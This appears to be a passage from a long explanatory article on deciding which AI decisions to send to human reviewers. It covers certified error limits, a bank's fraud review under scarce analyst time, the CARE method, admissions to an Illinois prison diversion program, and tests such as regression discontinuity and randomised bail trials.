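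Qiu and colleagues simulated this by randomly splitting each set of cases into calibration and test cases 200 times. No AI passed a 95% target on the set covering many specialties, so the table uses a 90% target for that set.

| Cases | Passed with one run | Met target on test cases | Passed, then fell short | All sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common acute conditions | 98% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
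| Acute abdominal pain | 17.5% | 96% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Many specialties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer | 28% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

Repeated runs helped with abdominal pain, where the AI's interpretation varied from one run to the next. The protocol did not allow automation on the last two sets, for different reasons. On the liver cancer cases, the AI was accurate enough, but a single error among the 60 accepted calibration cases was enough to fail. On the cases from many specialties, the AI would have accepted half and been right on only 55% of those, so more labels would not have helped. Syed and Yasaei call the first situation sample-limited and the second model-limited, and suggest comparing the observed error rate with the limit to tell them apart.

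A stricter target soon rules out automation in most simulations. At 98%, the protocol sent everyone to clinicians in 85.5% of the simulations for acute conditions and 88.5% for abdominal pain. Each calibration set had about 150 accepted cases, and one error among them was enough to rule out automation.

Refusing to automate is safe only if there are enough people to take over. Qiu and colleagues did not measure clinicians' time. A hospital that already has a doctor for every patient can follow the protocol, but a bank whose analysts can review only 200 of 1,000 payments can't send them all for review.

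### When too few cases qualify

The bank already has this problem at its certified threshold of 0.95. The AI can decide 600 payments and the analysts can review 200, which leaves 200 that the AI may not decide and the analysts have no capacity to review. To stay within that capacity, the bank would have to automate 800 payments, but at the threshold that does this, the upper bound on the error rate is 6.4%. Lonkar requires a threshold to satisfy both the error limit and the review capacity. If none does, the system does not qualify for automation, and the organisation must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

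Suppose the analysts review the 200 payments that score below 0.90, so the leftover payments are those between 0.90 and 0.95. Among the 200 sampled payments in this range, the AI made 21 errors. For simplicity, assume the AI would approve all the leftover payments, so each error is a missed fraud costing $90. Assume also that each analyst costs $250 a day.

| What the bank does with the 200 payments | Daily cost |
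|---|---|
| Hold them until an analyst is free | The backlog grows by 200 payments a day |
| Block them all | $1,790 from blocking 179 genuine payments |
| Hire ten more analysts | $2,500 in pay, plus the cost of their errors |
| Accept more risk and let the AI approve them | $1,890 from 21 missed frauds |

Holding payments works for a busy morning, but not when the shortage of reviewers returns every day. Of the other three options, blocking is the cheapest by a small margin, and it is the safe default if the limit applies only to missed fraud. If the limit covers every unreviewed decision, blocking far exceeds it, because about 90% of these blocks would be wrong. In intensive care, the safe default is to let the alarm sound. Syed and Yasaei limit errors only among silenced alarms, so a false alarm that sounds does not count against the limit.

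Hiring analysts costs more than it can save, since even perfect reviews would prevent only $1,890 in losses. The bank should do it only if missed fraud has costs that the $90 doesn't include, or if a regulator requires the limit. If the bank accepts more risk instead, it should justify the new limit on grounds other than the backlog, then test the threshold on new data.

The bank could also collect more labels. If the true error rate above 0.90 is 4.5%, roughly 11,000 labelled payments above that threshold would give the bank an 80% chance of passing a single test at the 5% limit. At one review per label, this would take all the analysts' time for about 11 weeks. But the 21 daily errors would remain, because the low error rate above 0.95 would offset a rate of about 10% between 0.90 and 0.95. The bank can prevent this by testing the range from 0.90 to 0.95 separately, since that range would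 fail.

Improving the AI is the only option that lets the bank automate more payments at the same limit while also reducing errors. It takes development time, and the bank has to certify each new version, normally with labels that were not used to train it.

### CARE: learning from reviews while keeping the limit

CARE, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, introduced in October 2026, uses each human answer both to improve the AI and to check it. The name stands for calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation. It handles yes-or-no decisions as follows:

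1. **Correct the AI.** CARE learns how the AI's probabilities differ from people's answers. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that applies what it learns from one case to similar ones. If people often overrule a driving model at one junction, CARE also adjusts its predictions at similar junctions.
2. **Recalibrate.** It fits several versions of the correction, each without some of the human answers, and tests each version on the answers it has not seen. Because people did not review a random selection of cases, CARE weights the answers to compensate.
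3. **Escalate.** It sets a confidence threshold for each case, which is higher when the versions disagree or have been confidently wrong. A case that doesn't exceed its threshold goes to a person, whose answer is final.

CARE can also send a case to a person because the answer would be useful for learning. In theory, the chance of a wrong final decision stays within the limit at every step, even as the correction changes. The experiments used approximations to save computing time, so their results are only indirect evidence for this guarantee.

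Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four datasets and report that it needed 25% to 81% fewer human queries than other methods. The table shows results for a 5% limit. The comparison method calibrates the AI's original confidence once and doesn't learn from later reviews. Its share of human answers includes the 10% or 20% of cases used for that calibration. The hate speech row is for one of eight AI models.

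| Dataset and decision | Human answers, CARE | Human answers, comparison | Final errors, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan: will a car come close to a collision? | 26.6% | 50.3% | 4.4% |
| HateBench: is a text hate speech? | 21.5% | 54.0% | 3.7% |
| iSafetyBench: does a workplace video show a hazard? | 21.7% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| ASIMOV: should a robot carry out an instruction? | 50.8% | 90.5% | 4.8% |

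Across the eight hate speech models, average error rates ranged from 3.7% to 5.3%, so at least one was slightly over the limit.

CARE needs the most human help at the start. On the driving data, it sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases to people and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Meanwhile, the corrected AI's own error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.6%. A bank that adopted CARE might therefore need extra analysts for the first few weeks.

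The driving results also show that a stricter error limit requires more human reviews. CARE sent 74.6% of cases to people at a limit of 1%, 37.7% at 3%, 18.1% at 7.5% and 12.4% at 10%. An organisation that could review only 20% of these cases would need a limit of about 7.5%. CARE uses whatever error limit it is given and does not cap the number of reviews.

It also assumes that the human is always right. The experiments used the datasets' reference answers in place of human ones. For driving, these came from a more detailed simulation. If real reviewers had been wrong on 5% of the driving cases they received, the final error rate would have risen from 4.4% to about 5.7%, above the limit. This estimate doesn't include any harm from training the correction on wrong answers.

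### A limit on all decisions or only on automated ones

CARE's 5% limit applies to all decisions, including those that people make. The thresholds that Cho and Sun and Qiu and colleagues certify limit errors only among the decisions that the AI makes alone. The two rates are related as follows:

overall error rate = (share automated × error rate among automated decisions) + (share reviewed × error rate after review)

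CARE automated 49% of the decisions on the robot instructions. Its overall error rate was 4.8%, but this was calculated as if the reviewed decisions were error-free, so about 9.7% of the automated decisions were wrong. If people review half the cases and never make mistakes, a 5% limit on errors across all decisions allows the AI to be wrong on 10% of the cases it decides. An organisation can also meet such a limit by reviewing more cases, without making its automated decisions more accurate.

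A limit on the error rate of automated decisions avoids this problem but doesn't cover reviewers' errors. If the AI is wrong on 2.5% of 600 payments and analysts are wrong on 10% of 400, the overall error rate is 5.5%, even though the automated payments are well within a 5% limit. The combined-error bound that Islam and colleagues prove for ConfTriage covers both parts of the system, but in ConfTriage a specialist AI model handles the uncertain cases instead of a person. For the bank, limiting the error rate of automated payments better protects customers whose payments nobody reviews. The bank can calculate the overall rate separately, using its tests of the analysts.

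Neither limit controls how much fraud the bank misses. If 100 of the 1,000 payments are fraudulent and all 15 of the AI's errors are missed frauds, it misses 15% of the fraud but is wrong on only 2.5% of the payments it decides. Syed and Yasaei found a similar difference with alarms. When they allowed up to 5% of silenced alarms to be genuine, the system silenced 105 of the 4,323 genuine alarms in the main set of test runs, or 2.4%. When they allowed up to 10%, it silenced 690, or 16%. A bank that mainly worries about missed fraud should limit the share of fraud that gets through. To show that this share is at most 5%, it would need to test the system on at least 59 labelled frauds and find that it let none through.

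## When cases compete for scarce places: admission to a prison diversion program

When a program has a fixed number of places, turning one person away lets someone else in, so whether a review improves the result depends partly on who gets the place. By contrast, when an analyst releases a blocked payment, the bank doesn't have to block another one.

In *Admission Decisions under Imperfect Classification*, Zhang, Shi and Ward (2025) study this problem at Adult Redeploy Illinois, which offers people convicted of minor offences treatment and supervision in the community instead of prison. According to Chicago Booth's *Can AI Reduce Prison Population*, the average intervention costs $5,000 a year, compared with $49,000 for prison. The program has limited places, and its officers have limited time to review applications. The researchers used simulations based on the program's data because it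 would be unethical to admit risky applicants as an experiment.

### The priority score

The goal is to give the program's places to the applicants for whom they do the most good, so Zhang, Shi and Ward calculate a priority score for each applicant. The score is the saving from keeping the person out of prison, minus the costs of the program and any new offence, according to Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*.

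The cost of new offences depends on the person's risk class, which nobody knows at admission. A model estimates the probability of each class from details such as age, criminal history, employment and housing. The priority score is the average over the classes, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose applicants are either low-risk or high-risk, and a year in the program saves $44,000 compared with prison. A new offence costs $100,000, and 10% of low-risk participants and 60% of high-risk ones commit one. Admitting a low-risk person is then worth $34,000 to the public, and admitting a high-risk person is worth −$16,000. An applicant with an 80% chance of being low-risk has a score of $24,000, and one with a 50% chance has a score of $9,000. Each applicant's true value is either $34,000 or −$16,000, so neither score matches it.

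Better models reduce this uncertainty, but much of it remains. FLAME, a system that uses a language model to infer information missing from the records, was about 75% accurate at assessing the risk of reoffending, compared with 45% to 60% for traditional models.

High-risk people can also score high, because some have problems that treatment can solve and so gain more from a place. *The Dynamic and Endogenous Behavior of Re-Offense Risk* (Chuwen Zhang, Shi and Ward, 2026) found in simulations that no single priority rule was always best. Whether to favour low-risk or high-risk people depended on how far ahead the program planned.

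In the 2025 study, admitting people by priority score is the best policy when the program knows everyone's true class. It is also the best policy when the program has only estimates, provided that a condition called likelihood ratio ordering holds. This condition means that the ratio of higher-scoring to lower-scoring people must rise from the worst true class to the best.

For example, take 100 people with high scores and 100 with low scores, and sort them by how much they would truly benefit:

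| True benefit | High scores | Low scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| High | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |

The ratio rises at every step, so the condition holds, even though the model badly overrates 20 people in the first group. The condition would fail if the high-scoring group contained more of both the best and the worst candidates. It supports ranking people by score, but individual admissions can still be wrong.

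### Doubt about the person and doubt about the boundary

The bank's 10% decision boundary comes from the costs of its two kinds of error, so it stays the same whatever other payments arrive. The boundary for admission to the diversion program depends on what else the program could do with the place.

Suppose one place is left, and one more applicant will arrive before another place opens. That applicant is equally likely to have a score of $10,000 or $30,000, so keeping the place free is worth $20,000. The program should admit today's applicant only if their score is above $20,000, so someone with a score of $24,000 would get in. If the next applicant had an 80% chance of scoring $30,000, the boundary would be $26,000, and the same person would not get in. With two free places, the program could take both applicants, so it should admit anyone with a positive score.

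*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) analyses the same dependence in college admissions and hiring. It shows that the dependence affects how well a model predicts who is accepted, even in otherwise ideal conditions.

The program has to estimate its boundary, which requires forecasting who will apply and when places will open. These forecasts are difficult. Chicago Booth reports that when Li, Castellanos, Shi and Ward tried to predict how long participants would stay, people with identical recorded characteristics stayed anywhere from a few weeks to a year or more.

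Zhang, Shi and Ward therefore split the uncertainty about an admission into uncertainty about the priority score and about the boundary. To see why this is useful, suppose an applicant's score is $30,000, give or take $12,000, and the boundary is $20,000, give or take $6,000. If the two errors are independent, the applicant is above the boundary by $10,000, give or take √(12,000² + 6,000²), or about $13,400. That range includes zero, so the decision is uncertain. If a review confirmed the score exactly, the margin would be between $4,000 and $16,000, and the program could safely admit the person. If the boundary were known exactly instead, the margin would be between −$2,000 and $22,000, and the decision would still be uncertain.

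For an applicant with a score of $22,000, give or take $3,000, a review would probably achieve little. Even if it confirmed the score exactly, the margin would still be between −$4,000 and $8,000, because most of the uncertainty is about the boundary. A rule that sends people to review whenever an interval crosses the boundary would treat these two applicants alike.

The two errors are not fully independent, because the same model scores everyone. If it overrates all applicants by $5,000 and places are scarce, the boundary is also about $5,000 too high, and the right people still get in. The wrong people get in when the model's errors affect some applicants more than others.

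The number of places also affects how many decisions are in doubt. Chicago Booth reports that automation works best when places are either very scarce or abundant, and that human review is most valuable in between. One likely reason is that more applicants score near the boundary when it falls in the middle of the range. If 1,000 applicants' scores follow a bell curve, about 197 of them are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the boundary when there are 500 places, compared with about 53 when there are 50.

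But borderline applicants receive about 99 of the 500 places (20%) in the larger program and about 21 of the 50 places (42%) in the smaller one. The smaller program therefore has fewer doubtful decisions, but a larger share of its places depends on them. Its officers may also be able to review all 53 borderline cases, which would be harder with the larger program's 197.

### How more review can make the result worse

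Zhang, Shi and Ward simulated two remedies for prediction errors: collecting more data and having people review some of the model's decisions. Both improved decisions on average, and human review helped most in cases where the model's admission decision was uncertain. But costs did not fall steadily as intervention increased, even though the simulated reviewers were always right, unlike the bail judges whose overrides raised misconduct.

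An example with three applicants shows how a correct review can do harm. The applicants compete for one place, and the program admits the one with the highest benefit if that benefit is at least 3.

| Applicant | Estimated benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | −5 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Without review, the program admits A, and the result is 2. If an officer reviews only A, the program learns that A's true benefit is 2, which is below the standard, and gives the place to B. The result is −5. If the officer reviews both A and B, the program turns both away and admits C, for a result of 4.

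The officer was right about A, but the program then relied on B's estimate, which was unreviewed and badly wrong. Even two perfect reviews can produce a worse result than none. Reviewing A and C instead of A and B would also give −5, because the program would still choose B, whose estimate of 5 is higher than C's confirmed 4.

One bad draw like this doesn't prove that review is harmful on average. If people with an estimated benefit of 5 really did average 5, replacing A with one of them would gain 3 on average, and drawing B would just be bad luck. Perfect information can't make the expected outcome worse for a program that has accurate probabilities and makes the best use of what it learns. If more review makes outcomes worse across many applicants, either the people next in line benefit less than their scores predict or the program is using the reviews badly.

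Scores are plausibly least accurate for the people next in line. The program sees outcomes only for those it admits, so it has little evidence about people who usually fall just short of admission.

Collecting more data can have the same effect as an incomplete review. If new records lowered A's estimate from 6 to 2 but left B's at 5, the place would go to B.

### Reviewing the competitors together

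The bank can rank payments by their individual gains from review because those gains add up, which isn't true when cases compete. In the example, reviewing A alone lowers the result by 7 and reviewing B alone changes nothing, but reviewing both raises it by 2. A ranking of individual gains would never select that pair.

It is safer for an officer to review candidates for a place in order until one meets the standard, and then offer that person the place. In the example, this takes three reviews and gives the place to C. If half of the people reviewed meet the standard, filling a place takes two reviews on average, so 40 reviews fill about 20 places. The program can fill its other places by score alone. If the scores of the people next in line are unreliable, filling 20 places this way is likely to be better than reviewing only the first choice for 40.

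When officers have time for only one review per place, its average gain is

share of first choices turned away × (average true benefit of their replacements − average true benefit of those turned away)

Suppose officers turn away 20% of first choices, and the replacements have an average true benefit of 1. If those turned away would have averaged −10, reviews add an average of 2.2 each. If they would have averaged 2, reviews lose an average of 0.2 each. A single review is therefore most useful for catching seriously bad admissions. Someone who falls just below the standard should keep the place unless there is good evidence that the next person is better.

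That evidence has to include a correction for overestimates. If people with an estimated benefit of 5 turn out to average 1, the program should keep A, whose benefit is known to be 2. The program may also do better by leaving the place empty for a while, which would give 0 instead of −5 in the example.

### Fairness adjustments when scores are uncertain

A program may want to adjust its scores so that one group doesn't lose places unfairly. In *Ensuring Fairness in Priority-Based Admissions with Uncertain Scores*, a 2025 workshop paper, Zhang, Shi and Ward warn that such adjustments can backfire because the scores contain estimation errors. They provide a framework for adjusting the scores so that a fairness intervention works with high confidence.

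Suppose past outcomes suggest that a model underestimates the benefit for women by 3 points on average, with a 95% interval of −1 to 7, and the program adds 3 points to every woman's score. This reduces the average error only if the true underestimate is more than 1.5 points. If it is 1 point, the adjustment leaves women overrated by 2 points, twice the original error. With ten times as much data and the same average, the interval would be about 1.7 to 4.3, and the adjustment would help at every value within it.

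*Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities* (2023) starts from the probability of each possible ranking and assigns places by lottery, rather than correcting the scores and then ranking everyone. If there is a 60% chance that one applicant deserves priority over another, always choosing the first gives the second no chance. A lottery could give them chances of 60% and 40%, although it would sometimes pass over the stronger applicant. The paper also shows that two notions of fairness under uncertain priorities are incompatible, so a program would still have to choose between them.

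Fairness can also reduce efficiency. In an earlier theoretical model by Zhang, Shi and Ward, giving two groups equal chances of intensive support reduced efficiency by more than 15% in some scenarios, according to Chicago Booth. Some policies that were fair in the short run made unfairness worse later. The model is simplified, so we can't infer from it how large these effects would be in Illinois.

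### Low-value requests that crowd out better ones

So far, the program has ranked everyone who applied. Many services can't rank applicants, so they allocate places at random or to whoever asks first. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that encouraging more people to apply can then make things worse. The paper studies systems in which an algorithm flags people who would benefit from a service and encourages them to request it.

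In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting the service unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. The value of serving someone is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks people perfectly. If requests exceed places, the service chooses among the requesters at random. The table follows from these assumptions and uses the expected number of requests.

| Share flagged | Requests | Average value per request | Total value, 10 places | Total value, 40 places |
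|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, the service should flag the top 60%, which produces just enough requests to fill them. With 10 places, it should flag only about 30%. Flagging another person then helps only if their value is above the average of those already making requests, because the new person may take a place from one of the others. Chan and colleagues call this cannibalization. Ten people make requests even without being flagged, so if the service flagged just enough people to fill the 10 places, it would flag nobody and achieve a total of 5.0 instead of 7.1.

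Chan and colleagues also ran simulations based on data from a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the value that the best threshold achieved. A less accurate model could also do better than a more accurate one. The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With each model at its best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 achieved up to 22.8% more value than one with an AUC of 0.826. AUC counts performance at every threshold, including those that a service with few places would never use.

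These results assume that the service allocates places at random, but Chan and colleagues found that their way of setting the threshold still worked when providers gave some priority to people with high scores. A diversion program that ranks its applicants is better protected, as long as the scores are good. It could still have the same problem with its officers' time if they reviewed applications in the order they arrived.

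The bank could also make this mistake. In the earlier example with four groups of payments, reviewing the 200 payments with the largest gains saved 37.5 units a day. Suppose analysts instead pick 200 at random from the payments the system flags. If it flags the 250 payments in groups B and D, each has an 80% chance of review, and the expected saving is 34 units. If it also flags the 150 payments in group C, where review achieves little, the chance falls to 50% and the expected saving to about 23 units.

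## Testing whether the allocation rule works

Suppose the bank has built a rule that ranks payments by estimated gain from review and wants to know whether it beats simpler rules. A fair test applies every rule to the same payments, with the same limit of 200 reviews, and adds up the cost of all the errors, including the analysts' errors. The test payments should be more recent than those used to build the rule, because a rule usually looks better on the data it was built from.

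### Total cost at the same capacity

In the earlier four-group example, the AI's errors cost 102 units per 1,000 payments if nobody reviews anything. The table compares this with several ways of using the analysts. It assumes that confidence scores are lowest where the AI errs most often, in group C and then group B.

| Payments reviewed | Reviews | Cost of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102 |
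| Random choice | 200 | 95.3 |
| Lowest confidence scores | 200 | 94 |
| Highest estimated gain | 200 | 64.5 |
| Best choice in hindsight | about 70 | 8.3 |

The best choice in hindsight is to review only the payments that the AI gets wrong and the analyst gets right. No real rule can do this. The hindsight figure assumes that their errors are independent. Even if the bank knew every group's exact error rates, as the benchmark for regret assumes, its errors would still cost 64.5 units. The gap between that cost and the hindsight figure shows how much the bank could save with better information about individual payments.

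Random choice belongs in the comparison because it can be hard to beat, as it was for some teams of simulated experts in FiFAR and for one of the rankings in the X-ray experiment.

The bank also needs an interval for the difference in savings between two rules. Ranking by gain saves 29.5 units a day more than ranking by confidence score, but one day's payments would give a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 59 units. Ten days' payments would narrow it to about 20 to 39. The bank would need the analysts' decisions on the 300 payments a day that only one of the rules would review. The proposed rule already sends analysts half of these. Reviewing the other half would add 1,500 reviews over the ten days, or seven and a half days of the analysts' time.

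### The same comparison at other capacities

One capacity may flatter a rule, so the bank should repeat the calculation for several and plot total cost against the number of reviews, with one line for each rule. These are the points on such a graph:

| Reviews per day | Random choice | Lowest score | Highest estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 50 | 100.3 | 101 | 79.5 |
| 100 | 98.7 | 100 | 74.5 |
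| 200 | 95.3 | 94 | 64.5 |
| 300 | 92.0 | 84 | 58.5 |
| 400 | 88.6 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 1,000 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |

With fewer than about 180 reviews, reviewing the cases with the lowest scores is worse than choosing cases at random, because analysts are nearly as bad as the AI in group C. With 400 reviews, it performs the same as the proposed rule, because both rules then cover groups B, C and D completely. A bank that tested only at 400 would therefore conclude that the new rule has no benefit. Beyond 400, the proposed rule leaves the extra reviews unused, while choosing the lowest scores sends cases from group A to analysts, which raises the cost.

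### Why accuracy on automated payments misleads

Many evaluations report only the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps. In the example, with 200 reviews a day, the AI is right on 94.9% of the automated payments when analysts review the payments with the lowest scores, and on 93.8% when they review those with the highest gains. The first rule is better by this measure, but its errors cost 94 units, compared with 64.5 under the second.

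This happens for two reasons. Reviewing group C removes many of the AI's errors from the automated payments, but the analysts then make nearly as many errors themselves. The first rule also automates the 50 large payments in group D, where each error costs five times as much. A rule can even raise the AI's accuracy on automated payments by sending hard cases to reviewers who always get them wrong.

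### A test on bookkeeping transactions

*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) compares two rankings at the same review capacity. It uses six months of records from an accounting platform where a model categorizes transactions and bookkeepers confirm or correct its answers. The bookkeepers had checked every transaction in the data, so the researchers could work out what would have happened if people had reviewed only 20% of them.

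One ranking used the model's raw confidence. The other used an estimate of the model's "self-knowledge", the probability that a bookkeeper would confirm its answer. A second model estimated this probability from the raw confidence and other details, such as how often bookkeepers had confirmed past answers for the same vendor and whether the amount was unusual for that vendor. The researchers tested both rankings on businesses that were not in the training data.

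| Ranking | Needed corrections left unreviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 80% |
| Raw confidence | 36.3% |
| Estimated self-knowledge | 29.1% |
| Perfect | about 23% |

The first and last rows follow from the study's other figures. Bookkeepers had corrected about 26% of the test transactions, so reviewing 20% of them can't cover all the corrections, even with a perfect ranking. Ranking by raw confidence achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over random review, and ranking by estimated self-knowledge achieved about 90%. The better ranking therefore missed corrections mostly because review capacity was limited.

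Sinha and Pandey's results suggest that the improvement came more from the extra information than from better calibration, although they attribute it to calibration. Recalibrating the raw confidence raised its AUC only from 0.662 to 0.672, while the self-knowledge estimate reached 0.845. A bank with a mediocre confidence score should probably add merchant and customer history to it before spending much time on recalibration.

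The study counts every correction equally, however much money is involved, and treats the bookkeepers' answers as correct. If bookkeepers saw the model's answer and wrongly accepted it, the model would look better than it was. The researchers haven't yet tried either ranking in live operation.

### Testing the intervals and the reviewers

If the rule costs more than the bank expected, testing its parts separately can show why.

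The bank should check the coverage of its prediction sets in each important group as well as overall. If sets with a 90% target contain the true label for 846 of 900 payments to established merchants and 54 of 100 payments to new ones, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for new merchants is 54%, with a confidence interval of 44% to 63%.

Checking an interval for an error rate is less direct, because the bank never sees the true rate. It can estimate the rate again from new labels, but because both estimates vary by chance, the new one will often fall outside the old interval even if nothing has changed. With samples of the same size, this happens about 17% of the time. The bank should instead compute a 95% interval for the difference between the two estimates and check whether it includes zero. If nothing has changed in any of 20 groups, about one of these intervals will still exclude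 zero by chance. The probability that four or more will do so is less than 2%, so chance would be a weak explanation for four.

The bank should measure the analysts' errors on the payments that the rule sends them, because these may be harder than the payments in an ordinary test. If analysts err on 12% of the payments they receive from group B, instead of the expected 5%, the 150 reviews there save 4.5 units a day instead of 15. The bank can estimate this error rate by having a second analyst investigate a random sample of reviewed payments without seeing the first decision.

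Speed and consistency are poor substitutes for this check. Sinha and Pandey built a behaviour profile that scored bookkeepers higher for quick decisions, few second thoughts and steady habits. Among those who rarely revised their own work, a group whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time scored higher than one whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time. However, a correction "survived" if no other reviewer overturned it, even if nobody looked at it again.

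### Whether more review steadily improves results

A bank that raises its confidence threshold sends more payments to analysts and expects the remaining automated decisions to become more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the conditions under which this is true:

- **C1, rank alignment:** a case with a higher confidence score is at least as likely to be right as one with a lower score.
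- **C2, no inversion zones:** for any two thresholds, the cases between them are, on average, no more accurate than the cases above the higher one.

C2 is necessary and sufficient for accuracy on automated cases never to fall as the bank raises the threshold. Accuracy above the old threshold is a weighted average of accuracy between the old and new thresholds and accuracy above the new one. If the AI is no more accurate on the cases in between than on those above the new threshold, removing them can't lower the average. C1 implies C2, so C1 is also sufficient.

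Doku suggests testing C1 with a rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, and C2 by dividing the scores into bands and looking for inversions. The bank should calculate a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy in any inversion it finds. Suppose the AI is right on 188 of 200 payments that score between 0.95 and 0.97, and on 276 of 300 that score higher. The lower band's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, but the interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the inversion may be due to chance.

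Drift can break both conditions. Doku trained a system to predict film ratings and measured its confidence by the number of past ratings it had. For new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system withheld more of its least confident predictions, up to 25%. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. The number of past ratings did not measure how tastes had changed. Disagreement among five models was a better guide to which predictions to withhold, and using it lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with only one small increase along the way.

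The bank could make the same mistake on a payment to a merchant with thousands of old records if criminals have just found a new method of fraud. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the payments would still be ranked in the wrong order.

Passing C2 doesn't prove that the ranking is good. For example, the AI might be right on 90%, 85% and 99% of payments in three equally large bands, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest. Raising the threshold past the first band and then the second increases automated accuracy from 91.3% to 92% and then to 99%, so C2 holds. But the bank would review the 90% band before the 85% band, which is probably the wrong order.

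Neither condition involves the reviewers or the cost of errors. In the four-group example, ranking by confidence score satisfies both conditions, but increasing reviews from 400 to 1,000 raises the total cost from 56.5 to 68.5 units. A bank that wants to know whether more review helps should also look at the total cost curve.

### Missing outcomes in past data

All these tests need the correct decision for each payment, which past records often lack because of selective labels. D'Amour encountered this problem when he advised a company that made small loans. The company could check whether applicants approved by a loan officer had repaid, even if the AI would have rejected them. It couldn't check this for applicants the AI would have approved but the officer had rejected, because they never received loans. The company could therefore use its data to measure the benefits of a stricter system,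 but not those of a more generous one.

Suppose the bank's old system blocked 40 payments that a new rule would approve. The new rule would save $400 if all 40 were genuine and cost an extra $3,600 if all were fraudulent. These bounds require no assumptions about the missing outcomes, but they are too wide to show whether the new rule is better.

A random audit can narrow them. Suppose the bank phones 20 randomly chosen customers with payments in this category and finds that 12 of the payments were genuine. The interval for the genuine share is 39% to 78%, so approving 40 such payments would cost between about $480 and $2,050 more than blocking them. Approving these payments makes sense only if more than 90% are genuine, so 20 phone calls are enough to show that the new rule is worse on them.

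### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

For some payments, the bank may already have enough information to measure the effect of deferral. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations.

If the AI makes a prediction for every case, the bank can compare it with the analyst's decision on each deferred payment. If the AI was right on 160 of 200 deferred payments and the analysts on 184, deferral raised accuracy on those payments by 12 percentage points. The bank still wouldn't know what analysts would have decided on the other 800 payments.

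When the AI's predictions for deferred cases are unavailable, for example because an outside auditor can't see them, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Payments on either side should be nearly identical except that a person reviews only those on one side. If decisions are right on 91% of 500 payments just inside the review group and 84% of 500 just outside it, review raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points at the threshold, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11 points.

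The result applies only near the threshold, but that is where the bank would use extra reviews. If the difference there is large, hiring another analyst may be worthwhile. If it is close to zero, the bank probably has enough analysts.

The comparison assumes that expected accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold if the same decision-maker handled both sides. The bank could draw the wrong conclusion if payments just inside the threshold also came from a different country or received an extra security check. The bank must also know the correct decisions on both sides, so it has to audit some of the unreviewed payments. If the threshold changes daily, the bank should measure each payment's distance from that day's threshold.

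A randomised test needs weaker assumptions. The bank could choose by lottery which payments near the threshold to review. It could also randomly assign whole days to the old or new rule, so that the test would include effects on queues and analyst fatigue.

### The pretrial experiments

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomised trial to test whether an algorithm improves bail decisions. It analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the PSA, so it could affect their behaviour only through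 the judge's decision.

The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then offended, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have offended if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but randomisation lets the researchers measure the *difference* in errors between judges with and without the PSA.

To see how, suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the PSA, the judge releases 580 people who stay out of trouble and 140 who offend. With it, the judge releases 600 and 150, so the PSA leads to 10 more wrong releases. Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 20 more of them with the PSA, so 20 fewer must receive unnecessary bail. Total errors fall by 10, although we still don't know how many errors each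 group contains.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds on how it would have performed. The uncertainty comes from cases where the PSA recommended release and the judge imposed bail, since nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. In the group where judges decided without the PSA, this happened in 9.4% of cases. By a formula D'Amour gives, data from that group alone would leave a range 19 percentage points wide for the difference in error rates. Using both groups narrows the range.

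Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the error rate. Following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. A version of the language model Llama 3, given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that even the best rule for choosing when to show the PSA would have reduced the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

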